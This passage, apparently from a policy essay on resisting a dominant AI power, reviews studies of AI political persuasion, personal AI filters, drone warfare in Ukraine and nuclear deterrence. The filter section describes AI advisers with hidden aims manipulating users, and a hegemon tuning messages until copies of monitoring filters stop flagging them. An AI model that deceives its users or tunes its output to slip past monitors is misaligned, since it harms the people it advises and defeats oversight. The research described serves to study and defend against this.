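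Secrecy is reasonable here because even a vague warning can help attackers find a flaw. But it gives power to those who learn of flaws first. An aspiring hegemon that supplied the AI, or a government that joined early, could have weeks to use a flaw that most holders had never heard of. In the PHP case, OpenAI and its partners brought in the White House's Super Intelligence Force and several other government bodies before the public knew. There is no sign that any of them misused what they learned.

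The hegemon would have some reason to get the flaws fixed, since it probably runs the same software. But it could fix only its own copies and tell no one. It could also report nine of ten flaws, earning the holders' gratitude, and still be able to use the tenth to break into their systems.

Holders could check the supplier's work with another maker's AI, provided that AI is reasonably capable and its maker isn't working with the hegemon. This protects better against a supplier that hides many flaws than against one that hides a few. If the second AI has a 50% chance of finding each hidden flaw, it has a 97% chance of finding at least one when there are five, but only a 50% chance when there is one. Even if it finds a flaw, holders couldn't easily prove bad faith, because honest searches also miss flaws.

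Mathematical proof can let a holder accept help from a supplier it doesn't trust. If the supplier's AI writes a program together with a proof that the program meets a security specification, the holder can verify the proof with a small, independent checker. The supplier's motives then don't matter for the properties the specification covers. The holder must still make sure that the specification itself is right.

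OpenAI has raised a more drastic way to deal with slow organizations: an always-on system that would scan the whole internet and either alert the owners of vulnerable websites or patch the sites directly. This would protect the most vulnerable organizations better than advice does. It would also let whoever ran it change software on other people's machines, which is much of what a hegemon would want. Holders might accept that from an institution they controlled jointly, but setting one up would take the kind of agreement that easy defense was supposed to make unnecessary.

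Britain is trying to reduce its dependence by building a "sovereign" AI system to find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*. How independent the NCSC's planned system makes Britain will depend on whose models it runs. Few firms or households could build anything similar.

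If a supplier cut off a holder's access, the holder would keep every fix it had already installed. It would still have to find the flaws in new software, probably with an open model some months behind the best. A holder that rarely changed its software could tolerate that lag for a while, but a firm that installed new code every week would become more exposed with each update.

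## AI persuasion and personal AI filters

A hegemon that could persuade people not to resist would not need to break into their computers. Votes, strikes and treaties all need enough people to support them, and one AI system can argue with millions of people at once. But each of those people could have their own AI that warns them of manipulation. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, includes such personal filters in his wider argument that weaker AIs could hold off the strongest.

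### How far a conversation moves opinion

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group, the average version of the AI moved opinion by 9.4 points. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move it by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in a conversation than in a single 200-word message.

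A hegemon's greater computing power would help it less in persuasion than in many other contests. Training a model with ten times the computing power made it about 1.6 points more persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o of equal size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had refined them differently after their main training. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than a point. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would persuade best. Using it raised a small open model from about 6 points to 9, level with one of the GPT-4o versions. A holder with modest means could therefore make the case for resistance nearly as well as a hegemon could argue against it, though this would not protect the holder from being persuaded.

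The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, and their claims were then less often accurate. Telling the models to use facts and evidence raised the average persuasive effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points but cut the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62% for the newer GPT-4o. In the most persuasive conditions, the AI made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 30% of them were inaccurate.

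The false claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion, since telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive. A filter that only removed falsehoods might therefore reduce persuasion only a little. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. If the claims caused that increase, removing six or seven false ones would reduce an effect of 15.9 points by roughly 2. The filter would do more if people who saw several errors stopped trusting the remaining claims.

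### Newer models and lasting effects

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, against highly motivated people, among them 56 elite debaters. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight paid hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it.

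When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. Because the effects fade, a hegemon would have to time its persuasion well or keep repeating it, which is easy for an AI. Even a temporary effect could have lasting consequences if it swayed a decision that is hard to reverse, such as a vote to give up an alliance or hand over control of a country's AI systems.

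No company's model is far more persuasive than the others. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared four models from late 2025 on 6,157 people. It found the strongest effect for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the weakest for Grok 4, but the estimates are uncertain enough that the two may not differ.

Changing someone's opinion is also different from changing what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt et al., 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, in which a conversation with an AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. The AI versions that changed attitudes most did not win the most signatures, and most of the gain came from people who already agreed with the cause. A coalition could use AI this way to get its sympathizers to act.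 A hegemon would want those sympathizers to stay at home, but the experiments did not test whether AI can talk people out of acting.

All these studies paid people to take part, and few voters would choose to spend ten minutes debating policy with a campaign's chatbot. That limits outside persuaders more than it limits a company whose chatbot people already consult every day.

### Warnings

A short notice can halve a chatbot's persuasive effect if it reveals the chatbot's instructions. In an experiment with 1,500 UK adults, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, used the same persuasive chatbot for everyone and varied only what people were told about it. The chatbot moved opinion by 12.6 points with no notice and by 13.1 points with a label identifying it as AI. The label added almost no information, since at least 98% of people in every group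 knew they were talking to a machine. When the notice also revealed the chatbot's instructions, including the instruction to hide its aim, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

Since August 2026, European Union law has required chatbot providers to tell users that they are dealing with an AI. On this evidence, that rule does little against persuasion. A duty to disclose intent would do more, but it depends on the persuader telling the truth, and a dominant power might be able to ignore the regulator.

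A general warning does not require such honesty. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some of their 3,208 American participants that language models may have motives of their own and can present information selectively. This warning reduced the AI's effect on participants' opinions by 48%. In the second of the two experiments, also revealing which side the AI would argue made no significant difference. Anyone could give such a warning to everyone at almost no cost. Its weakness is that it applies equally to an honest AI recruiting for a coalition. Orchinik and Rand found no significant loss of general trust in AI, but they did not test whether the warning also weakens persuasion that would benefit people.

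### Fact-checks and context notes

People already use AI to check what they read. *Fact-check?* (2026) cites a count of more than 1.5 million requests to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. On 188 posts, Grok 3 agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time, while the professionals agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. Grok 3 did nearly as well as the professionals, but the professionals' disagreement suggests that many claims people ask about have no verdict everyone would accept.

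On the social network X, contributors propose context notes for misleading posts, and X displays a note only if people who usually disagree both rate it helpful. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran an AI that wrote 1,614 of these notes over three months and compared them with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. On average, raters on the left, in the center and on the right all found the AI's notes more helpful than the human ones. X displayed 13% of the AI's notes and 18% of the human notes, but the AI often had to start later, so its notes collected fewer ratings.

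According to Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, AI writers have helped raise the number of Community Notes displayed on X each day by 86%. These notes are a shared defense, because one good note reaches everyone who sees the post, whether or not they have a filter. But contributors can't see private conversations with chatbots, where the experiments found the largest effects. Notes also need agreement between raters with different views, so X would display very few in a dispute over a hegemon if the hegemon's supporters and opponents rated every note differently.

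### Assistants that watch the conversation

A personal AI filter can monitor a private conversation. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), the closest test so far, had 120 people make four decisions with an AI adviser's help: hiring a job candidate, choosing an investment fund, picking a business strategy and deciding how much access to give a coding assistant. In two of the four, the adviser had a hidden aim, such as selling a high-fee fund. Without a filter, it succeeded 65.4% of the time. For some participants, a second AI read the conversation and sent private warnings, which cut the adviser's success rate to 30.4%. The filter also made people warier of honest advisers, whose success rate fell by 8.6 percentage points.

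The filter was a weaker model than the adviser, which is encouraging for holders whose AI lags behind the hegemon's. In simulations where another AI played the user, persuaders succeeded 34.7% of the time without a filter, 13.5% with a weak one and 10.8% with one as capable as the persuader. The lag might matter more against a hegemon, because the persuaders in these tests were ordinary models with a hidden goal and had not been trained to get past a filter. A hegemon could run copies of popular filters, test a dozen versions of each message against them and send the most persuasive one they didn't flag.

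How well warnings work also depends on their design. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong et al., 2026) tested four kinds of filter on 150 people who were planning a trip and researching a presentation with a manipulative AI. Warnings during the conversation reduced how often people followed the AI's slanted recommendations from 71.7% to 53.7%. Briefing people beforehand did not significantly help, and neither did live warnings that required a written answer. Even with the filters, 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative message.

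Since people seldom notice manipulation, a filter that runs only when they ask it a question will miss most of it. Practice with an AI may not teach them to notice it either, so the filter has to run continuously. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that talking to an AI made people believe fewer false claims but did not give them a lasting ability to spot them.

Nobody appears to have tested a political persuader against a personal filter. The two filter experiments covered purchases, plans and work decisions, and participants in the political experiments had no filter. People may hold political views more firmly than a preference between two funds, or they may ignore a filter that questions an argument they like.

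### What two real campaigns achieved

On October 8, 2026, OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, a report on Russian and Iranian influence campaigns whose ChatGPT accounts it had banned. The Russian operators ran a "Social Research Center" that claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Its main purpose was to damage Ukraine's reputation there, and it also tried to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia. Antoniuk (2026) explains in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the center's local staff apparently did not know whom they worked for and did much of the published research themselves. The operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough to draw official denials.

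The Iranian operators invented seven Western journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). The operators' AI-written comments on social media appear to have attracted little attention.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI placed the Russian campaign in Category 5 of its rating scale, the first it had disrupted at that level. But the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write progress reports for a superior, which gave them a reason to exaggerate. A claim can spread far enough to draw an official denial without changing anyone's mind. Neither campaign relied on the long private conversations that worked so well in the experiments, so the results are little evidence of what a government could achieve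 with such conversations.

A personal filter would have struggled to flag the research center because its staff wrote real research in good faith. OpenAI could connect the center to Russia because the operators had described their work to ChatGPT. A hegemon that ran its own models would leave no such record with an outside company.

### Why protecting oneself is not enough

Suppose that 52 of 100 voters favor resisting a hegemon, and that the hegemon's AI converts 10% of the supporters of resistance who have no filter. If none of them has a filter, resistance loses 5.2 votes on average and no longer has a majority. To keep its majority, resistance must lose fewer than two votes, so fewer than 20 supporters can be without a filter and more than 32 of the 52 must have one.

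This assumes filters work perfectly. The warnings and filters in the experiments were roughly half as effective, and some did worse. The table shows how many of the 52 supporters need a filter in each case.

| Share of unfiltered supporters converted | Votes lost if nobody has a filter | Perfect filters needed | Filters needed if each halves the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.6 | 13 | 25 |
| 7% | 3.6 | 24 | 47 |
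| 10% | 5.2 | 33 | More than 52 |
| 20% | 10.4 | 43 | More than 52 |

At a conversion rate of 10%, filters that halve the risk of conversion can't preserve the majority even if every supporter has one. That rate is plausible among people who talk to the AI. In the 2026 experiments with expert persuaders, 48% of those who began opposed to a policy favored it after talking to the AI. But 10% would be high for a whole electorate, because most voters would never have the conversation.

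A voter can install a filter without a treaty or anyone's permission, and it may protect that voter's opinion completely. But even a voter with a perfect filter will live under the hegemon if too many others go without one. Voters are also tempted to pass the buck, since one more filter will rarely decide a vote. Still, people have selfish reasons to get one. The filter that cut a dishonest broker's success in the investment task would be worth having even for someone who never votes.

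Supporters can also win votes back. If their own AIs convert 10% of the 48 opponents, resistance gains 4.8 votes and ends with 51.6, even without filters. Equally good persuaders on both sides then nearly cancel each other out, much as Zuckerberg expects of lawyers in court, but only if both sides can reach the voters. Filters that stop the hegemon's arguments may also stop the coalition's. A larger initial majority is safer than either remedy, because with 60 supporters, resistance would lose six votes and still win.

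### Who controls the filter

A filter that watches every conversation is well placed to manipulate its user. Suppose all 52 supporters have perfect filters, except that the hegemon secretly controls one supplier, whose filters let the hegemon's messages through. At a 10% conversion rate, the hegemon can take away the majority if only 20 supporters use that supplier. If people trust their filter so much that its own advice converts 20%, ten customers are enough. A market where most people use assistants from one or two companies would be easy to capture, however good the filters were.

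A supplier's choices can also override the user's. In an experiment in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), researchers told GPT-5.2 to argue for a conspiracy theory, but people's belief in it fell by 14 points. Most people would welcome that result, but the same kind of control would let a supplier decide which causes its AI will defend. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues warn that suppliers could gain influence this way even if everyone had equal access to the best models.

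X's context notes offer one way to limit a supplier's power. SpaceXAI runs the system and wrote the AI that drafted 52% of the notes displayed in June 2026. But it has published the code for both that AI and the system that scores notes, and human raters decide which notes appear, as Miller and colleagues describe. Users still depend on the company to follow these rules, because it runs the platform.

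A holder could avoid relying on a single supplier by running an open model at home, perhaps alongside another company's filter. The results with weak filters suggest that this might work reasonably well. Poonsiriwong and colleagues chose an open model for their filter partly so that private conversations could eventually stay on the user's machine. But two filters would give more false alarms, and the holder would have to decide which to trust when their results differed.

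People may not choose the filter that protects them best. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites research in which flattering chatbots endorsed users' views almost 50% more often than other people did, and users trusted them more for it. Political loyalty could also affect the choice, since people who asked Grok for fact-checks in 2025 leaned Republican and those who asked Perplexity leaned Democratic. A hegemon could try to divide its opponents by giving each camp a filter that agreed with that camp's views on everything except whether to work with the other camp.

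## Drones and air defense in Ukraine

Since February 2022 Ukraine has held off a much larger attacker, increasingly with cheap, partly autonomous weapons. According to Just Security, Ukraine spends an estimated 40% of its economic output on its military and Russia 7.5%, yet Ukraine's total is less than half of Russia's. Russia's economy is therefore more than ten times as large as Ukraine's on these figures, which is about the gap between the hegemon and one holder in the threshold model. The gap in military spending is much narrower because Russia has committed a far smaller share of its output, as Hirshleifer's paradox of power predicts.

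The offense-defense balance in Ukraine differs between the ground war and the air war. On the ground, Russian soldiers have to cross land that Ukrainian drones constantly monitor, and few get far. In the air, Russia can damage cities and power plants even if only some of its drones and missiles get past the defenses.

### The front line

In the first half of 2026, Russian offensives moved about as fast as the Allied advance at the Somme in 1916. *Russian Blood and Treasure*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, puts the average advance at 50 meters a day toward Kostiantynivka and 90 toward Sloviansk. In the opening weeks of the invasion, Russian columns covered between 3,000 and more than 7,000 meters a day.

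Drones now make it dangerous to move anywhere within a "kill zone" 20 to 40 kilometers deep. CSIS cites some estimates that they cause more than 90% of Russian casualties. CSIS estimates that Russia suffered two or three casualties for every Ukrainian one during most of the war, but nearly eight in the first half of 2026, and attributes the change largely to drones. Russia was then losing 30,000 to 34,000 soldiers a month and recruiting about 27,000. Its losses kept rising, to more than 68,000 killed or wounded in November, according to *Les pertes de l'armée russe ont doublé en un an* (Saillofest, 2026).

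Russia has gained little territory despite these losses. UNITED24 Media's *Russia's invasion of Ukraine has slowed to a crawl* reports, using CSIS data, that Russia took 4,831 square kilometers in 2025, or 0.8% of Ukraine. Saillofest, using figures from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), another American research group, calculates that Russia gained less than 20 square kilometers on net in November 2026 and has lost about 300 on net since March.

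The casualty ratio overstates how much drones alone favor defense. Ukraine also uses minefields, trenches and artillery, and CSIS attributes Russian losses partly to poor training, corruption and low morale. A better-led army might have done more against the same drones.

The same advantage keeps Ukraine from retaking lost territory. Its most successful counterattack of early 2026 advanced about 90 meters a day, no faster than the Russians. Russia still holds about 20% of the country, most of which it seized in 2014 or in the first weeks of the 2022 invasion, before drones were widespread at the front. Stronger defense helps whoever holds the territory at the time, so if AI made defense easier only after a hegemon's first conquests, it would help the hegemon keep them.

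### What AI does on the battlefield

Most military drones need a radio or satellite link to a pilot, and jamming can break it. Onboard AI can take over for the last part of the flight. The Hornet, an attack drone that Ukraine has fielded, costs roughly $6,000. CSIS reports that its software picks out targets in live video, tells real vehicles from decoys and guides the final approach. This helps Ukraine strike supply vehicles well behind the front, which weakens an offensive before its soldiers reach the trenches. Ukraine also uses AI-assisted systems from the company SkyFall to identify and destroy small Russian drones.

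However, the Hornet has not made Ukraine independent of outside links. A photograph in Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) shows a Hornet carrying a terminal for Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. AI can replace the link in the last moments of a flight while the drone still relies on it earlier in the journey.

In these reports, "swarm" often means many drones flying at once rather than drones that coordinate themselves. The new swarming methods in CSIS's *Russia's Massed Strikes* are overlapping flight paths and staggered waves, which human planners can arrange. CEPA's *How Russian Drone Developers Outpace the West* describes a network already in use, in which some drones circle to relay signals so that operators can steer others remotely. DroneXL's *Ukraine is scaling up interceptor drones* (2026) reports that Russia was experimenting with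 swarm tactics meant to defeat targeting software. None of this is good evidence that large autonomous swarms are in regular use.

Nobody has separated AI's contribution from that of cheap drones in general. CSIS lists AI-enabled drones as one reason for the higher Russian losses but does not estimate how much they contributed. The Ukrainian front is therefore better evidence about cheap precision weapons than about a contest between two advanced AIs.

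### Drones and missiles over the cities

For long-range attacks, Russia relies mainly on the Shahed, an Iranian-designed drone that explodes on impact. Re: Russia (2025) cites Ukrainian interception rates of 94–97% from August 2024 to February 2025, falling to 82% in May and 86% in June as Russia launched more drones. *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (Owl Insight, 2026) counts 6,421 drones launched in night attacks in November 2026, of which Ukraine downed about 82%.

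Damage can grow even when the percentage of drones that get through stays steady. At late-2024 rates, two or three drones got through on an average day, compared with about 38 a night in November 2026. The comparison is rough because the counts come from different trackers and include decoys, but it fits Garfinkel and Dafoe's expectation that a warship's defenses would let more missiles through as both attack and defense grow.

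Ukraine responded with interceptor drones, which ram the attacking drone or explode beside it. In January 2026, interceptors destroyed 70% of the 1,704 Shaheds that Ukraine brought down, according to Economist figures reported by DroneXL. By the spring, the interceptors seemed to be succeeding. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) found that Russian launches fell noticeably after a peak in May. Russia then turned to jet-powered Shaheds, which were too fast for the existing interceptors, and launched around 350 in June and 1,500 in July. Harasym and colleagues blame Ukraine's leaders for not preparing. DroneXL had reported Russian tests of jet-powered drones as early as March.

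By the last week of November, Ukraine was shooting down 77% of Russia's jet-powered drones and stopping 91% of its other drones. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*, calculates that 255 jet-powered drones and roughly 70 others still got through. Fenbert (2026), in *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*, reports that on December 6 Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said the rate for jet-powered drones was 80% and called the remaining 20% "a bloody awful situation".

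Ballistic missiles are much harder to stop. CSIS's *A Tale of Two Strategic Attacks* reports that Ukraine intercepted only 10.2% of them in 2026. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian forces lose initiative across most front sectors amid record October losses* (2026) summarizes ISW's view that Russia shifted to concentrated missile attacks on cities because of heavy casualties and falling recruitment, and that it aims to force Ukraine to surrender. An attacker that fails in one domain can move to another, as the "single domain theorem" assumes. Missile attacks have not yet made Ukraine surrender, so it is uncertain whether they are enough to win the war.

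### What it costs to stop a hundred drones

Whether the air war looks affordable or ruinous for Ukraine can depend on which prices are compared. Air Force Times' *Novel interceptor drones bend air defense economics in Ukraine's favor* (2026) puts the price of an interceptor drone at $3,000 to $5,000 and its average success rate above 60%. A Shahed drone costs Russia as little as $35,000, and a missile for the American Patriot air-defense system costs over $3 million.

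Suppose Russia launches 100 propeller-driven Shaheds, which cost $3.5 million in total. Ukraine sends a $5,000 interceptor at each and a second at any that survives, and each interceptor has a 60% chance of success. The first attempts bring down 60 drones and the second attempts another 24, for a total of 84. The 140 interceptors cost $700,000, a fifth of what Russia spent. The table shows what happens if Ukraine also fires Patriot missiles, assuming they never miss.

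| Ukraine's defense against 100 Shaheds | Cost | Drones that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Up to two interceptor drones for each | $0.7 million | 16 |
| The same, plus one Patriot missile | $3.7 million | 15 |
| The same, plus a Patriot missile for every survivor | $48.7 million | 0 |
| A Patriot missile for every Shahed | $300 million | 0 |

Firing one Patriot missile is enough to make the defense cost more than the attack. Stopping all the drones costs Ukraine about 14 times what Russia paid for them, even when interceptors shoot down most of them.

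In the cheapest case, Ukraine spends $2.8 million less than Russia, but 16 drones get through. If they do more than $175,000 of damage each on average, Ukraine loses more in damage and defense spending than Russia spent on the attack. A hit on a power substation can easily exceed that average, while a drone that lands in a field does almost no damage. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes* found that Shaheds hit their targets less than 10% of the time, so Russia paid about $350,000 per target struck. *Russia's Massed Strikes* later put the hit rate at nearly 20%, which roughly halves the cost per target.

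The inputs are uncertain. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's interceptor drones now account for 30% of air defense kills* says that a Shahed can cost upwards of $100,000, which would raise the break-even damage to about $580,000 per drone. Many drones in a real attack are cheap decoys, which lowers the attacker's average cost. The calculation also leaves out Ukraine's radars and crews and does not apply to jets.

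A third attempt at the 16 surviving drones would cost only $80,000 more and would leave about six, so money is not what limits the interceptors. The limit is that crews have to spot a drone in time and be close enough to reach it, while Russia chooses where to attack. CSIS's *The Geography of Coercion* argues that drones can put pressure on a country even when they miss, because the defender has to protect a wider area and stay on constant alert.

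Counting only money, the interceptors give Ukraine a defense multiplier of about 5. If Russia spent twice as much as Ukraine, a multiplier of 2 would be enough to offset that spending. Yet Ukraine is still vulnerable to air attack, contrary to the threshold model, because every drone that gets through damages the power grid, no matter how much the overall costs favor Ukraine.

Ukraine can use the same imbalance against Russia. According to Owl Insight, Russia's defense ministry reported destroying 15,848 Ukrainian drones in November, more than twice the number Russia launched in its night attacks. CSIS says that Ukrainian strikes have caused fuel shortages and reduced Russia's refining capacity but have not crippled its war effort. A smaller power with cheap long-range weapons can therefore hurt a larger one even if it cannot protect itself.

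### The case against a drone revolution

Before most of this evidence existed, Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) argued in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* that drones had changed much less than enthusiasts believed. They studied the fighting in western Libya in 2019–20, the Syrian civil war and the 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan over Nagorno-Karabakh, and found no support for the claims that drones favor attackers, make weak states a match for strong ones or eliminate close combat.

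Their explanation is that air warfare has been a contest between hiding and finding since the 1960s. Aircraft try to avoid radar while locating targets, and air defenses try to find aircraft without revealing their own positions. Drones have joined this contest but not ended it, so they need electronic warfare, other weapons and skilled crews to succeed. Azerbaijan had all of these, many from Turkey, while Armenia had no significant outside help. Azerbaijan used decoys to expose Armenian air defenses, which its forces then destroyed. Even so, about 400 Azerbaijani special forces had to take the decisive city of Shusha on foot, in fog that kept the drones from supporting them.

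The war in Ukraine supports much of this argument. Drones have not made ground easier to conquer, and Russia still has to send infantry to take it. The race between Shaheds and interceptors also looks like another instance of the contest that Calcara and colleagues describe. They also argued that drones alone cannot overcome military inferiority and applied this claim to Ukraine, but it is harder to test because Ukraine has never fought with drones alone.

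The argument fits the war in Ukraine less well on cost and close combat. Calcara and colleagues expected modern war to become more demanding and expensive, and they studied drones weighing over 600 kilograms. The drones that most changed the front in Ukraine are much smaller, and a country can afford to lose thousands of them. If drones do cause 90% of Russian casualties, infantry still matter for holding ground but do little of the killing. Calcara and colleagues acknowledged that their evidence covered only the drones of the time, so the experience in Ukraine limits the scope of their conclusion more than it refutes it.

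Their advice to governments has held up best. They concluded that a great power could rebalance a drone-heavy war by giving its ally air defenses, electronic warfare equipment and people who know how to use them. Ukraine's allies have been doing much of this, and Ukraine is weakest where supplies run short.

### What Ukraine needed from others

Ukraine could hardly put 40% of its output into the military and still pay for pensions, schools and hospitals from its own taxes. Foreign grants and loans have covered much of the shortfall. Without that money, Ukraine might not have met the survival condition in Hirshleifer's account of anarchy.

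Air-defense missiles are the most obvious shortage. Ukraine produced 100,000 interceptor drones in a year, according to its National Security and Defense Council's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026), but they cannot substitute for the American PAC-3 missiles that Patriot systems fire at ballistic missiles. Russia has exploited this limited supply. CSIS's *Drone Saturation* notes that the attacks used up expensive Western interceptors even when the cost exchange favored Ukraine. Even with enough money, Ukraine could not replace them quickly if its suppliers had none to spare.

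Access to US intelligence has also proved unreliable. Washington cut it off in early 2025 to push Ukraine toward peace talks. *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026) reports Ukraine's claim that it again went several days without vital warnings of ballistic missile attacks in October 2026. The United States denied withholding anything.

Satellite links gave one company and one government even more direct influence. Many Ukrainian interceptors and long-range drones use Starshield, the military version of Starlink. On October 14, 2026, the terminals stopped working above 100 miles per hour (160 km/h). Ukrainian forces had no warning, and some missions failed, a military communications specialist said in The Insider's *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones* (2026). Interceptors lost contact with their pilots when they flew fast enough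 to catch jet-powered Shaheds. President Volodymyr Zelensky blamed the limit for successful attacks on electrical substations.

Militarnyi reports that SpaceX imposed the limit at the White House's request. Musk denied responsibility and said the use of Starshield was up to the US government, while SpaceX later told Ukraine there were no restrictions, only a technical problem. Who made the decision matters little to a holder that depends on the link. SpaceX had also limited Russia's access to Starlink earlier in the year, which CSIS thinks worsened Russian command problems and helped Ukrainian counterattacks. Control over one network thus helped Ukraine in the winter and hurt it in the fall, without any change in either army's weapons.

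Ukraine seems able to hold its front through a short interruption in outside help, but its cities suffer almost at once. Andrii Biletskyi, who commanded a successful Ukrainian offensive over the summer, told Ukrainian media that changes to Starlink had affected military operations only briefly and had hurt civilians more. Ukraine also got better at intercepting jets while soldiers were still reporting the speed limit, so the restriction hindered interception but did not prevent it.

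Both sides rely partly on foreign companies to build their drones. Harasym and colleagues cite a report that a Chinese state-owned company supplied Russia with 46 tonnes of raw material for carbon fiber. Ukrainian manufacturers have also relied on Chinese-made parts, and a partnership between Ukrainian and American companies produced the Hornet. If a supplier to both sides favored one of them, the balance could shift even if the designs stayed the same. AI holders that buy chips from the same few manufacturers as the hegemon would face the same risk.

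Foreign money, intelligence and weapons helped produce the defensive advantage that CSIS measured, so the stalled Russian offensive does not show that Ukraine could have stood alone. We cannot observe how the front would have fared without that aid. Van Evera's measure of strong defense likewise included alliances. The case does show that a strong local defense let Ukraine's partners help without sending armies, which they were reluctant to do partly because of Russia's nuclear threats. They avoided chain-ganging, and a coalition that only had to send supplies was easier to hold together than one that had to fight.

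This looser arrangement left Ukraine exposed to its partners' politics. The Trump administration pressed Ukraine to stop attacking Russian oil refineries because fuel prices were rising before the US midterm elections. Ukraine resumed the attacks on October 15, the day after the Starshield limit appeared, though no source shows a connection. Still, a holder whose supplier can disable its defenses has to consider the supplier's wishes, even when they conflict with its plans.

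Ukraine is gaining something to offer its allies in return. Its factories can make interceptor drones at two to three times the rate the country needs, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian P1-Sun drones down 3,000-plus Shaheds in 2026* (2026), so it could supply allies who face the same kind of attack. Those allies would then have a reason to keep providing Ukraine with missiles and satellite links, because their own air defense would depend partly on Ukraine.

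## Nuclear deterrence and threats to sabotage AI projects

No country can reliably stop a large nuclear attack, but some states that face nuclear weapons are fairly safe from conquest by much stronger rivals because an attacker would suffer devastating retaliation. Ease of attack alone therefore doesn't force weak states into coalitions. This contradicts the premise that a holder who can't stop the hegemon has no protection except a coalition.

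Nuclear deterrence can work across an enormous gap in resources. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told 80,000 Hours that the United States and South Korea together have a 1,000-fold economic advantage over North Korea, but little ability to coerce it on issues it cares about. In the threshold model, a lone holder would need a defense multiplier of 1,000 to be safe at that ratio. North Korea is allied with Russia, but Russia could not block an American nuclear attack on North Korea either.

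### How retaliation replaces defense

A state that relies on deterrence needs weapons that could survive an enemy's first strike, get past the enemy's defenses, and do more damage than the enemy is willing to suffer. The enemy must also believe that the state would use them. Strategists call the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack a second-strike capability.

Suppose a state has 300 warheads, and a surprise attack destroys all of them except 60 on a submarine at sea. If the attacker's defenses stop half of those, 30 get through. If the attacker would not accept even ten warheads landing on its territory, it has no good reason to attack, whether it owns 500 warheads or 5,000. Its greater wealth matters only if it can buy a way to find the submarine, stop more of the warheads or prevent the order to fire.

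Winter-Levy adds that the outcome of a dispute between nuclear powers depends less on strength than on which side cares more and will accept more risk. This helps a weak state defend its territory or its government, since it usually cares more about them than the attacker does. It helps less in disputes that matter equally to both sides.

### France's independent deterrent

Pierre Marie Gallois, an air force general who helped shape French nuclear thinking, argued around 1960 that a weak state could deter a strong one if it could do more damage than its conquest was worth. France therefore did not need to match the Soviet arsenal. He wrote of the "equalizing power" of the atom, much as Jervis later called fortifications a great equalizer. Gallois also doubted that any government would risk the destruction of its own cities to save an ally, so he thought France needed its own weapons instead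 of an American promise of protection.

If conquering France is worth 10 to an attacker and French retaliation would do it 100 in damage, the attacker can expect to lose more than it gains when the chance of retaliation is above 10%. If the conquest is worth 50, the chance has to be above 50%. A hegemon seeking control over AI might therefore accept a risk that would have deterred the Soviet Union from invading France.

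France still refuses to seek parity with larger arsenals. The French defense ministry's guide, *La dissuasion nucléaire française*, explains that France always has at least one of its four missile submarines at sea with nuclear weapons aboard. Others can join it at short notice, and fighter aircraft carry a separate nuclear missile. France makes its own warheads, and only its president can order their use.

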